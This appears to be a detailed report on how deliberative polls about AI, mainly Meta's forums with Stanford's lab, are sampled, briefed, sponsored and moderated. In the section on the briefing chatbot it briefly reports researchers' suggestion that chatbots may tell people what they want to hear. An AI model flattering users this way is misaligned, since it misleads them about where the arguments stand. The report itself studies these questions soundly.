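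2. The gender balance is now right, but graduates make up 58 percent of the weighted sample. Scaling them down to 40 percent, and everyone else up to 60, corrects this.
3. The second adjustment has pushed women down to 47 percent, so the program corrects gender again, then education, and continues until both are right.

After raking, a woman with a degree counts as about 0.6 of a person and a man without one as about 1.7. In 2023, YouGov raked on education and on age and gender combined, and in the United States also on race.

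In the example, 20 men without degrees now stand for 34. This improves the estimate if they think like other men without degrees. If they joined because AI fascinates them, the weighting gives extra influence to unusual people, even though the sample's published demographics look perfect. Chang and colleagues write that the results are weighted "and therefore" generalizable. That follows only if, among people of the same age, gender, education and so on, willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots is unrelated to opinions about chatbots, which is hard to believe. Langer quotes a warning from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, that "claims of 'representativeness' should be avoided" with volunteer panels.

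### What the margin of error leaves out

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent margin of error on a result near 50 percent is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), or 4.9 points for the 393 American participants. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, and pollsters express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the weights increase the variance. The raking example has a design effect of about 1.2. If the American sample had a design effect of 1.5, which is plausible for a sample that needed more correction, its 393 people would give the same precision as a simple random sample of 262, and the margin would rise to 6.1 points.

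Margins of error for smaller groups are much wider. The October 2025 poll on AI policies had 202 participants nationally and 52 in Colorado, which gives margins of 6.9 and 13.6 points before any design effect. A ten-point difference between Colorado and the country could easily be due to chance.

All of these figures assume random selection. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in surveys. Pollsters sometimes report a credibility interval instead, but AAPOR urges caution because the interval depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

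The usual margin of error omits selection bias, which can be larger than the margin itself. If a fraction *r* of the population would take part, the bias is (1 − *r*) times the difference in support between people who would take part and people who would not. With *r* at 9.5 percent and a difference of 10 points, the estimate is off by about 9 points. Quadrupling the sample to 1,572 people by inviting more panel members would cut the margin of error to 2.5 points but leave the bias at 9 points. The usual margin is therefore best read as a minimum. It is enough to dismiss a small difference, but not to establish that a large one holds for the public.

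### How many had used a chatbot

The opinions of people who did not take part are unknown, so the practical test of a sample is to compare participants with respondents to a good survey on something related to those opinions. For polls on AI behavior, prior use of AI is the obvious choice. Before deliberating, 59.5 percent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

Three months earlier, Pew Research Center had asked 5,057 adults from its randomly recruited panel whether they had used ChatGPT, and *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 18 percent had. Because Pew asked only about ChatGPT, the figure leaves out people who had used only other chatbots, but later surveys with broader wording suggest that this explains little of the gap. The 2024 and 2026 figures come from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) and *About half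 of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

| Group | Date | Had used | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American participants in the poll | October 2023 | ChatGPT or similar chatbots | 59.5 |
| US adults | July 2023 | ChatGPT | 18 |
| US adults | 2024 | ChatGPT | 23 |
| US adults | 2024 | AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | 33 |
| US adults | February 2026 | AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | 49 |

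The participants of October 2023 were more likely to have used a chatbot than the American public was more than two years later. Age cannot explain their high rate of use, because even among adults under 30, only 33 percent had used ChatGPT in 2023, far below the participants' 59.5 percent. Education cannot explain it either, since the figure was 32 percent among college graduates who had heard of ChatGPT. The difference must come mostly from who joined the panel and who accepted the invitation, and weighting by age and education does not remove it.

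How much this distorts the results depends on how far users and non-users disagree. Chang and colleagues report that the two groups generally had similar views, with few significant differences in Brazil and Germany. In the United States, however, users were about 20 points more in favor of humanlike chatbots before deliberation, and 20 to 30 points more in favor of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. These gaps generally narrowed slightly afterward.

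If the true share of users was 18 percent instead of 59.5, a 20-point gap in support between users and non-users would inflate overall support by 41.5 percent of 20, or about 8 points. A 30-point gap would inflate it by about 12. After deliberation, 51.7 percent of the American participants favored chatbots that are as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. Even if the gap on that proposal had shrunk to 15 points by then, and 30 percent of Americans had used some chatbot, which is a generous estimate, corrected support would be about 47 percent, short of a majority. The finding that most Americans did not favor allowing romance is safer, because correcting for the extra users would push support below the 36.6 percent that the poll found.

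The same problem probably affects later polls. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that large majorities of the 2024 participants had already used AI, including nearly 70 percent in Turkey. The problem also complicates comparisons between years. Before deliberation, 49.8 percent of American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2 percent in the 2025 poll on glasses, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Americans' views of AI may have worsened, or the second sample may have included fewer enthusiasts.

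Pollsters can correct part of the imbalance by adding AI use to the weights. In the 2023 American sample, each user would count as 0.3 of a person and each non-user as 2. That alone produces a design effect of 1.7 and a margin of error of about 6.5 points, which is worth accepting to remove a bias of 8 points. Inviting more non-users from the start would be better, since YouGov had already interviewed more than 4,000 Americans and could have asked them all about chatbots before sending invitations. Some bias would remain with either method, because non-users who volunteer to discuss chatbots for a weekend are probably more curious about them than other non-users.

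### Which public, and who is missing

Whether 59.5 percent is too many users depends on whom the poll is meant to represent. On its page about the forums, Meta says they allow it to learn from "the people who use our platforms and technologies." *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the poll as feedback from Meta's users, then in the next sentence draws conclusions about "the public in these regions." The 2023 sample had too many non-users to represent chatbot users and far too few to represent the public. An organizer has to choose which group to represent before recruiting, because no set of weights suits both.

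Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that the choice of whom to sample also affects which concerns count. In polling that Dai describes, AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A sample of users is sensible for a question about the layout of a chatbot's settings, but it is a poor choice for questions about AI glasses, which record people who never bought them, or about the proposals on using a chatbot to manage a relationship with someone who may not know about it.

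A sample of the general public includes such bystanders, but it includes few people from small groups with a lot at stake. In the poll on glasses, some participants supported automatic processing for people with disabilities, who might otherwise have to keep granting permission. If 2 percent of the population had a disability that made this important, a sample of 319 would include about six of them, who would barely affect the average. The organizers could recruit an extra group of perhaps a hundred people with such disabilities and report its results separately.

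YouGov recruited only adults in 2023. There are good reasons not to put children on video calls with strangers, but a company should not treat adults' ratings on companionship or romance as the views of teenagers who use its chatbots. Teenagers could give their own views in a separate forum, with parental consent and trained moderators.

People who are offline are harder to include. For its 2025 international survey on AI, the Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed people face to face in Brazil, India, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Meta has also polled all five countries, but online. Meta says it provides participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare where needed. This should help a panel member with a poor connection or small children, but not a person who never joined an online panel. Language also excluded people in 2024. Participants deliberated in English, Hindi,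 Turkish or Arabic, so an Indian who speaks only Tamil or a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa could not take part.

The four countries that Meta chose for the 2023 poll all have many Meta users, as Chang and colleagues note. That choice is sensible for a company that wants to know what its customers think, but agreement among these countries does not show agreement across the world. Pooling the samples would not solve this, since the 414 Spaniards would count for more than the 393 Americans even though Spain has far fewer people.

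The choice of countries can also change a poll's main finding. In 2023, before deliberation, 56.4 percent of respondents in Germany and 49.8 percent in the United States thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In the five countries of the 2024 poll, the share before deliberation ranged from 62.7 percent in South Africa to 77.2 percent in Nigeria. That poll found support for personalized AI agents, but a poll in Germany might have found less. There is no evidence that Meta picked the countries for their optimism, and asking people outside the West was a good idea. But a company that can choose any country should explain its choice before it sees the results.

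### Getting reluctant people to accept

Little is known about who accepts invitations to these polls and why. Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* examines the 2023 poll, but its abstract doesn't report who accepted. Pew's overcount of voters suggests that civic engagement makes people more likely to join, and the figures on ChatGPT suggest that interest in technology does too.

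Payment is the most direct way to attract people with neither interest. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that researchers at an August 2026 workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part. At $10 an hour, six hours of deliberation would earn $60, which might attract people who are short of money and enthusiasts who would have come unpaid. It is unlikely to persuade a busy nurse who doesn't care about chatbots, though a few hundred dollars might. Higher pay also affects who takes part, but the need for money is probably less closely tied to opinions about AI than enthusiasm for AI is. Organizers should publish the amount and pay most of it after the final survey to reduce attrition.

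Switching to a randomly recruited panel would also help, and such a panel could be large enough. In the United States, 9.6 percent of the people interviewed in 2023 took part. At that rate, a random panel the size of Pew's 2023 survey would yield about 490 participants, more than the opt-in panel did. The rate might be lower among people who had not volunteered for a survey panel, so the organizers should budget for reminders and phone calls.

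Organizers could first ask whether people would join a paid weekend discussion of a public issue, and tell only those who say yes that the issue is AI. They must tell them before they commit, but waiting until this point lets organizers see how many people drop out when they learn the topic, and whether most of those people have never used a chatbot.

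## Writing the briefing materials and deciding who writes them

The organizers give participants briefing materials, which for many will be the most they have ever read about AI. According to Democracy Technologies, the 50-page pack for the 2023 poll covered the idea behind the forum, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. Participants who know little about chatbots cannot easily tell whether such a pack is fair, and the organizers have assured them that it is. Its writers can therefore sway readers more easily than advertisers can, because people know that advertisers want to sell them something.

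### What the materials contain

A writer can tilt every part of the materials, from the definitions to the arguments for and against each proposal, without writing anything false.

The definitions in a survey determine what people are agreeing to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reprints a note from the 2023 survey that defined "informing" a user as "somehow reminding or notifying them" that the chatbot's makers had designed it in a particular way. Under this definition, a company could inform users by telling them that its chatbot has a memory, without telling them what it remembers. If the note had defined informing as showing users what the chatbot will keep before it keeps anything, the same proposals would have described a different product.

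Examples of how an AI system is used shape what participants picture. A page on AI glasses could open with a blind man whose glasses read him a menu, or with a woman who learns that a stranger's glasses filmed her at the gym. Both things can happen, so a writer could include only one of them without saying anything false.

The writer of a section on limitations has to describe the harm a product can do when it works as its maker intended, as well as what it does badly, such as misreading a sign or inventing a fact. Glasses that record constantly, for example, are a bigger threat to bystanders when they work well. If the section covers only the failures, as it usually does, readers may conclude that the product will be fine once engineers improve it.

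A quiz in the survey on glasses gives some idea of what participants learned. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that the share of Americans who could correctly describe frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51.2 to 78.7 percent. The share who could correctly describe hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, rose from 38.4 to 55.0 percent, and the share who answered correctly on how AI models learn rose from 40.0 to 47.2 percent. But only 13.4 percent could say what kind of data language models use, compared with 12.0 percent before. Random guessing among four answers would do better, so the question may have been at fault. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve people's understanding of how AI works. This gap is serious because the same forum asked people on what terms they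 would share personal data to improve AI.

Participants also receive briefing material during the discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform, which plays audio and video introductions and displays next to each agenda item only arguments that the organizers have vetted in advance. When the platform prompts a quiet participant to speak, it can suggest the vetted argument that the group has discussed least. It does not correct false statements.

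Limited discussion time makes the list of arguments even more influential. Gelauff and colleagues record 3.8 scheduled hours of small-group discussion for the 2023 poll, which allowed at most six minutes on average for each of the 38 proposals, less any time spent on introductions or questions for the experts. The listed objections appear on every screen, but a group will consider any other objection only if a member thinks of it in that time. Organizers who have limited time for checking should therefore start with the video scripts and the on-screen arguments, which reach people who never opened the 50 pages. They should also check every language version, because approving the English text doesn't cover the translation that Brazilians will read.

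### Checking one proposal's arguments

One proposal in the poll on glasses was that the glasses should always process the wearer's surroundings and decide independently when to record. The table below shows an invented briefing page for this proposal. Its arguments draw on reasons that American participants gave in their discussions, including accessibility, emergencies, bystanders' privacy and misuse of data.

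| For | Against |
|---|---|
| A blind commuter arrives at an unfamiliar station. Her glasses read the departure board to her before she has to ask. | Some people may have privacy concerns. |
| A car hits a cyclist and drives off. Her glasses have already recorded the license plate. | Data could potentially be misused. |

The page has two arguments on each side, and all four are reasonable. It would still push most readers toward the proposal.

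The most obvious problem is that the left column is more vivid, because it describes two people in trouble while the right column describes nobody. A fairer page might include a man in the waiting room of an addiction clinic who never finds out that another patient's glasses recorded his face.

The arguments also differ in strength. "Data could potentially be misused" applies to every digital product, so it gives no particular reason to oppose this one. A stronger version would be that constant processing creates footage of places the wearer never chose to film, which a hacker or the manufacturer could obtain. The commuter's story doesn't justify letting the glasses decide when to record, because she only needs them to process her surroundings. But the proposal combines the two, so her story wins support for both. The cyclist's story does concern recording, but glasses that start recording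 only when they detect a crash might serve her nearly as well.

The invented page also cites no sources, and a writer could make it worse by crediting the commuter's story to university researchers and the privacy concerns to "critics." Even a careful writer will find more evidence for one side. A manufacturer can survey its customers about how useful the glasses are, but it has no list of the bystanders those customers recorded. As a result, writers will tend to give percentages for the benefits and use words like "may" for the harms.

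Giving equal numbers of arguments for and against a proposal is not always fair. For some proposals, such as making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, good objections are much easier to find than good arguments in favor. A writer who must supply the same number of each will add weak arguments in favor or leave out good objections. A better standard is whether well-informed supporters and opponents would each accept their side's arguments as the case they would have made.

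Organizers can test a draft before the event by showing it to about 50 people who have no connection with the project and asking them to guess who paid for it. If most name the manufacturer, the draft needs more work. Organizers can also ask these readers how convincing each argument is. An expert should try to improve the arguments with low ratings, though a low rating doesn't prove bias, because some arguments are weak.

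### Who wrote and who vetted them

The Behavioural Insights Team says on its website that it wrote the briefing materials for the 2023 poll, which the advisory committee vetted. One excerpt it published explains how chatbots work, and another shows how one proposal could look in practice. The firm had already worked with Meta on two earlier forums and describes the relationship as an ongoing partnership. A consultancy is more independent than Meta's own staff, but less independent than a writer who isn't seeking more work from the company. The firm also analyzed a sample of the discussions afterward, so it helped interpret a debate for which it had supplied the arguments.

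| Poll | Who drafted the materials | Who vetted them |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | Behavioural Insights Team | An advisory committee, members not named |
| AI agents, November 2025 | Not stated in the lab's announcement | Collective Intelligence Project, Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions, and others |
| AI glasses, November 2025 | Not stated in the lab's report on the United States | An advisory committee, members not named |

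Chang and colleagues call the 2023 committee "distinguished," but in describing the poll's design they neither name its members nor say who appointed them. NBC News noted in *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* that the experts were also anonymous. Without names, people outside the project can't tell whether the committee included any critics of Meta.

The Industry-Wide Forum was more open about who vetted its materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said the vetters included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital-rights nonprofit), and academics from Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur. They checked the materials for balance and accuracy, and some of them also sat on the expert panels. This saves time because those panelists already know what participants have read. But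 a participant who doubted something in the briefing might have ended up asking someone who had approved it.

Naming the vetters also lets outsiders see their other roles. The Collective Intelligence Project, which also advised the forum, announced that it had joined Stanford and the six companies in convening the event. An organization that has publicly celebrated an event as a partner would find it hard to delay that event over a slanted page in the briefing materials. The Collective Intelligence Project does have expertise, and there is no sign that it approved anything it thought unfair.

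### How a sponsor could shape the result

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, like Meta, have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024). The case against letting such companies sponsor polls about their own products does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

The company begins by choosing a topic it is comfortable with. It pays for the event, so every contractor and partner knows that an unhappy sponsor may not come back. It is also the main source of facts about its own products. Only the company knows how often its staff look at recordings, how many users find the button that deletes their history, or what it plans to do with the data next year. Vetters can check the claims in the briefing materials, but not facts the company has left out. If the company also helps choose the vetters, it can pick fair-minded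 people who share its assumption that the product should exist. Even though everyone works honestly and the document contains nothing false, participants then spend a weekend weighing only the objections that the company finds acceptable.

When the results are published, the organizers' wording can appear as part of what the public wants. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best experience," as long as users know about it. The phrase about the best experience came almost unchanged from the proposal. Participants never chose between that purpose and others, such as keeping people talking for longer or selecting advertisements for them.

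Critics can also point out that in all ten national samples the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has compared from its 2023, 2024 and 2025 polls, more participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu said the 2023 increase "underscores the value of informed discussion." A skeptic would attribute it to how the briefing was written.

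Other results fit the skeptic's account less well. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, which promotional material would be unlikely to cause. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, and some people may simply have liked the technology.

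In the poll on glasses, participants rated the proposals about recording twice, once for the present and once for a future ten years away in which AI glasses are common. Any manufacturer would welcome the assumption of that future, and if participants absorbed a sponsor's assumptions, it should have made them more accepting of recording. After deliberation, Americans' support for always-on glasses was almost the same in both cases, at 16.0 percent for the present and 16.2 percent for the imagined future.

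A moderate version of the critique still holds. Participants can clearly reject positions a sponsor might favor, but it is harder to rule out that the materials make them warmer toward AI in general or keep certain objections from coming up. To find out, organizers would have to give different briefings to different groups, which a later section discusses.

### What the organizers reply

Meta says working with outside experts helps it "mitigate against any biases." The organizers can also point out that every proposal comes with opposing arguments, that the lab publishes materials, and that the university rather than the company analyzes the data.

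Outside vetting is a good defense against crude manipulation. A digital-rights group would probably notice a false claim about privacy law or a loaded adjective. Vetting is a weaker defense against omissions, especially if the vetters receive a finished draft and have a week to comment. People who edit a document tend to improve the existing paragraphs, and few will ask for a new chapter.

Including opposing arguments in the briefing materials ensures that participants hear some objection to every proposal, and the platform prompts them to discuss arguments they have neglected. But if the strongest argument against a proposal is missing, the materials will give participants only weaker ones, and the platform will prompt them to discuss those.

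Publication is the best of the four replies, because it lets anyone judge the materials without trusting the organizers. For its October 2025 poll on AI policies, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab posted the briefing materials next to the final report. Organizers of every poll should do the same. But readers still can't tell from the final version what a sponsor asked the writers to remove, and if the materials are published only after the event, nobody can correct them in time.

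University control of the analysis makes it difficult for a sponsor to bury or distort an awkward result. Meta is also supporting a group of independent researchers who will evaluate the data from its forums, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. They may well find statistical mistakes, but the briefing will already have affected the ratings, and no reanalysis can recover what participants would have said after reading something else.

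Hewitt and colleagues otherwise treat deliberative polls as a model of legitimate influence, but they concede that experts cannot choose briefing material from a "view from nowhere." The same is true of every textbook and newspaper, and it is no reason to stop briefing people. But it does mean that organizers cannot guarantee neutrality. It is more useful to tell readers who wrote the materials, who paid for them, and what the writers considered and left out.

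### The chatbot that answered from the briefing

In the poll on glasses, 56.5 percent of the American participants used a chatbot before the event that declined any question the briefing materials did not cover. The restriction makes sense because a general chatbot might give one participant an outdated statistic and another a rumor, and the organizers would not know what people had learned. A restricted chatbot can still help someone who finds 50 pages of reading daunting, or who would be embarrassed to ask another person what "frontier AI" means.

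Vetting a briefing document does not ensure that a chatbot's answers about it will be balanced. A participant who asks why anybody would want glasses that record all the time may get a list of advantages and stop there, although the printed page would have shown the disadvantages alongside. The chatbot can also reduce a long objection to half a sentence. It also gives more influence to whoever wrote the briefing, because a participant who suspects that something is missing will be asking a source that has the same gap.

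Using a chatbot to explain AI raises a further concern, because a helpful chatbot can make people think better of the technology. For participants who did not otherwise use AI tools, it may have been a rare encounter with a chatbot. The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues offers some reassurance. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six general chatbots, most of them about proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including 34 from the 2023 poll. A control group talked to the chatbots about travel. People who discussed the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as the original polls' participants, but the control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with an AI system was not enough to produce these shifts.

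The experiment also bears on the dispute over authorship. The general chatbots moved people in broadly the same direction without the 2023 briefing materials, so those shifts probably did not depend entirely on the Behavioural Insights Team's wording. The evidence is limited, because the proposals kept their original wording and the chatbots' makers have their own interest in how people see chatbots. Opinions moved closer together in the original polls but spread slightly further apart after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. This difference should worry anyone who wants chatbots to do more of the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear.

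Organizers who offer a briefing chatbot should make it give the opposing argument whenever it gives one side, and have the vetters test it with leading questions. They should also keep its log, with the participants' permission. The questions it declined to answer show what people wanted to know that the briefing left out, and the expert panel could answer the most common ones. To learn whether the chatbot changes opinions, the lab would have to offer it to a random half of the participants. Comparing those who chose to use it with those who did not would mostly reflect existing differences between people who like chatbots and people who don't.

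### Better ways to write the materials

The easiest improvement is to keep a public record of changes to the briefing. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers who deliberate about AI systems, recommends documenting the agreed definitions, the standards of evidence, the reasons for including each participant, and the arguments and counterarguments. The organizers could publish every draft with the sponsor's and vetters' comments, and give a reason for each comment they rejected. If a company asked them to remove a paragraph on advertising, everyone would see the request. The contract would have to require comments in writing, because otherwise the sensitive ones would be made by phone and left out of the record.

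A record of changes does little to improve an argument that was poorly written to begin with. The best remedy is to let opposing sides draft their own arguments. For a question about always-on glasses, a manufacturer and an association of blind people might write the case in favor, and a privacy group the case against, with the same word limit. Each side could then add a short reply to the other, and an editor would correct only facts and length. Both sides want to win, so neither would settle for a vague line like "some people may have privacy concerns." The organizers still have to choose who writes for each side, and a sponsor will prefer mild opponents. They also have to pay the groups they choose, since a small nonprofit cannot match a company's writers for free. Some questions have more than two sides, which makes the briefing longer and harder to follow.

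AI tools could help find what a draft is missing. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes Policy Synth, a toolkit whose AI agents search the web for evidence on a topic, which is then used to write briefs. It also proposes using AI to map where experts with conflicting views agree and where things remain unclear. Such tools would quickly collect objections that the drafters overlooked. They should not replace real opponents, who know which facts a company would rather not discuss. A poll on AI should also not rely on a sponsor's model for the search.

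Participants could also call their own witnesses, which is the only remedy that can repair an omission the writers, vetters and sponsor have all missed. In 2023 the two sessions fell on consecutive days, which left no time to find anyone, but Gelauff and colleagues note that some online deliberations have spread their sessions over several weeks. At the end of the first session, the groups could vote on whom they still wanted to hear from, such as a former content moderator or a teacher whose pupils wear the glasses. The organizers would then have a week or two to find that person. A list of suggestions with space for other names would help participants who are new to the subject and may not know whom to ask for. The break would increase attrition, because some participants will not return.

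Independent funding would address the critique most directly, but it is the hardest remedy to arrange. The Industry-Wide Forum had six sponsors, which weakens the influence of any one company. DoorDash, for example, has little reason to protect Meta's advertising business. But all six want people to use AI agents, so they do not check one another on that point. A foundation or a public body could pay instead. Failing that, companies could pay into a fund that commits to several polls in advance, so no sponsor could punish the lab for one embarrassing result.

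Even an independently funded poll would depend on the companies for facts about their products. The organizers should therefore let the vetters send each company written questions before drafting begins. The briefing should include the answers and list the questions each company declined to answer.

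## Running the small groups and the expert sessions

Participants all read the same briefing but discuss it in different small groups of strangers. In one group, an enthusiast may talk for half the hour, and in another, nobody may like the proposal. If these differences changed people's opinions, the final survey results would partly depend on chance group assignments. Organizers try to prevent this with a strict procedure, and in all the polls with Meta, software has enforced it instead of a human moderator.

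### An hour in a small group

Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, describe a typical session of about an hour. Participants log in at the starting time, and the software fills the groups one at a time, picking at random from those who have arrived. The organizers used to assign people in advance, but they could not predict who would turn up, so the groups came out uneven. Random assignment stops friends or like-minded people from choosing to be in the same group. But latecomers often end up together in the last few groups, and if they are late because of a long shift or a bad connection, those groups will differ from the rest.

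After a welcome video, instructions and introductions, a recorded voice presents the first item on the agenda, and arguments for and against it appear on the screen. Each participant's microphone stays muted until they press a button to speak. The speaker then has 45 seconds, while others wait in a queue that everyone can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, and the speaker's clock stops during the interruption. People mostly interrupt to report a sound problem or ask for clarification.

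A session usually covers three to six items, each with its own allotted time. A participant who thinks the group has finished with an item can start a private vote on moving on. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two people. In a group of ten where only three respond, two people can end the discussion of that item for everyone. If no vote passes, the software moves the group on once the item has run 20 percent over its time.

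The group never votes on the proposal itself. Moderators of in-person deliberative polls also avoid a show of hands, because people may find it awkward to change a position they have just declared in public, and undecided people may copy the majority.

The time limits leave little room for an exchange of arguments. If each of the four sessions in the 2023 poll on chatbots set aside the usual 15 minutes for writing questions and five for recorded instructions, groups had about four minutes for each proposal instead of six. That is enough for five full turns, so in a group of ten, half the members could not have spoken about a given proposal unless others kept their turns short. With 20 proposals, the same schedule would have allowed about ten turns on each.

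### Software in place of a moderator

Human moderators in a deliberative poll mainly keep time, encourage quiet people to speak and keep the discussion civil. Gelauff and colleagues turned each of these duties into rules for software. The guidelines for in-person moderators also tell them not to express opinions, add information, correct false statements or push for agreement.

The platform sends a private prompt to anyone who has not spoken for a set time, typically three minutes, whereas a human moderator would have to single out a shy person in front of everyone. It also prompts the whole group after 20 seconds of silence. To detect incivility, the platform transcribes speech, scores it for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. When it flags a remark, or a participant reports someone for abuse, it asks the other members of the group for their view and passes the result to a human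 supervisor, who can message the speaker, mute them temporarily or remove them.

From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept the platform from showing the prompts, although its logs recorded them as shown. Gelauff and colleagues disclose this in an appendix. The fault affected the most recent polls, which were the 2025 poll on AI policies and the two forums of November 2025, one on agents and one on glasses. In all three, the software neither encouraged quiet participants nor reminded groups of arguments they had neglected.

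Researchers can use the fault to test whether the prompts matter. The platform normally skips some prompts at random, so its developers can compare people who received one with people who did not. They could also check how often quiet people spoke up in 2025 when a prompt was due but did not appear. If the rate was about the same as in 2024, when the prompts worked, the prompts do little.

Gelauff and colleagues cite three comparisons with human moderators or in-person events. In the earliest, participants on the platform were about as satisfied as those in an in-person deliberation on a similar topic. In Finland in 2023, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on a video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. A 2025 trial in Nepal, which used a simpler audio-only version of the platform,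 was mostly consistent with the Finnish result.

The Finnish trial is good evidence that removing the human moderator does not change the overall results much. But similar shifts in opinion do not show that the discussions were equally good. A group whose members deferred to a confident engineer could shift as far as one whose members weighed the arguments. The two trials were about Finnish fuel taxes and Nepali farming, and such an engineer would have more authority in a discussion of AI.

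The main argument for using software to moderate is scale. The 2022 forum on the metaverse used 890 online rooms and 19 languages, and few organizers could train and pay enough neutral moderators for that. A human moderator may still be worth the money in a small poll, or for participants who struggle with the technology.

### An AI moderator for a discussion about AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* describes the platform planned for the 2025 poll as "AI-assisted". The platform uses AI to transcribe speech, estimate toxicity, track which arguments have come up and combine the groups' questions for the experts. It is odd to have AI supervise people's conversation while asking how far they trust AI, but participants mostly deal with a timer and a queue, which need no AI.

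Telling people that AI will help run a deliberation may affect who comes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, three done by AI and three by people. When AI did the task, respondents were slightly less interested in taking part (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected a slightly worse discussion (by about 0.22). These effects were concentrated among people who saw AI as risky or of little benefit, and people with a high opinion of AI showed hardly any reluctance. Mentioning AI in the invitation could therefore tilt a sample further toward enthusiasts, and the 2023 American sample already had too many chatbot users. The respondents only read descriptions, though, and some might mind less after trying such a platform.

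Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that people disliked AI that summarized or organized arguments but had little objection to AI that checked facts. The Stanford platform does nearly the opposite of what people preferred, since it uses AI to combine questions and doesn't check facts.

Using the platform could also change what participants think of AI. A smooth session may improve their opinion, while a false accusation of abuse would worsen it. Organizers cannot detect this effect from the control group, because its members never use the platform. They could test for it by assigning human moderators to a random third of the groups and comparing how participants with and without a human moderator rate AI afterward. They should also tell invitees exactly what the software does, because "AI-assisted" may suggest a machine that judges people's opinions.

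A more ambitious approach has AI write the group's conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants first write down their opinions. A language model drafts many group statements, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system uses those rankings in a simulated election to pick a winner. Participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. In experiments, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. After the round of criticism, however, the system gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified.

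A deliberative poll should not use a machine mediator between its two surveys. The poll is supposed to measure how far people still disagree after discussion, and a mediator that looks for common ground would reduce that disagreement. The mediator could be useful afterward. For example, many Indian participants in the poll on glasses wanted both individuals and governments to decide how people use them, and a mediator could help a follow-up group write one rule that respects both wishes.

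### Domination, convergence and movement to extremes

Critics fear that group discussion distorts opinions in three ways. People with more education or status may pull the others toward their views. Members may converge because disagreement is unpleasant. And a group that leans one way may move to a more extreme position as it talks.

Researchers, some of whom run deliberative polls themselves, looked for all three in 21 polls, 16 in person and five online. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The researchers put each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three numbers for each combination:

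- **Convergence** is *s*₁ − *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after. It is positive if opinions moved closer together.
- **Movement to extremes** is *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the group's average opinion started above 0.5, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ if it started below. Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages before and after.
- **Domination** is *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the advantaged members' average started above the group's, and *m*₁ − *m*₂ if it started below. The researchers defined advantage by gender, education, income and all three combined.

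| Distortion | How often it occurred (%) | Average size on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 59.5 | 0.013 |
| Movement to extremes | 45.4 | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7 to 48.5 | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion had no tendency either way, each distortion would occur about half the time. Only convergence occurred more often, and it would reduce the spread of opinions by just 0.13 points on the 0-to-10 scale that the AI polls use. People did change their minds, with the average participant's opinion moving by 2 points on the same scale.

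These results make it unlikely that deliberative polls routinely distort opinion. They do not show that every group worked well, because an average near zero could include some groups that a forceful member dominated and others that rebelled. The measures would also miss a change in which five supporters and five opponents of a proposal swapped sides, since the average and the spread would stay the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, makes a similar point about standard measures of polarization. It also links changes of opinion to well-reasoned arguments.

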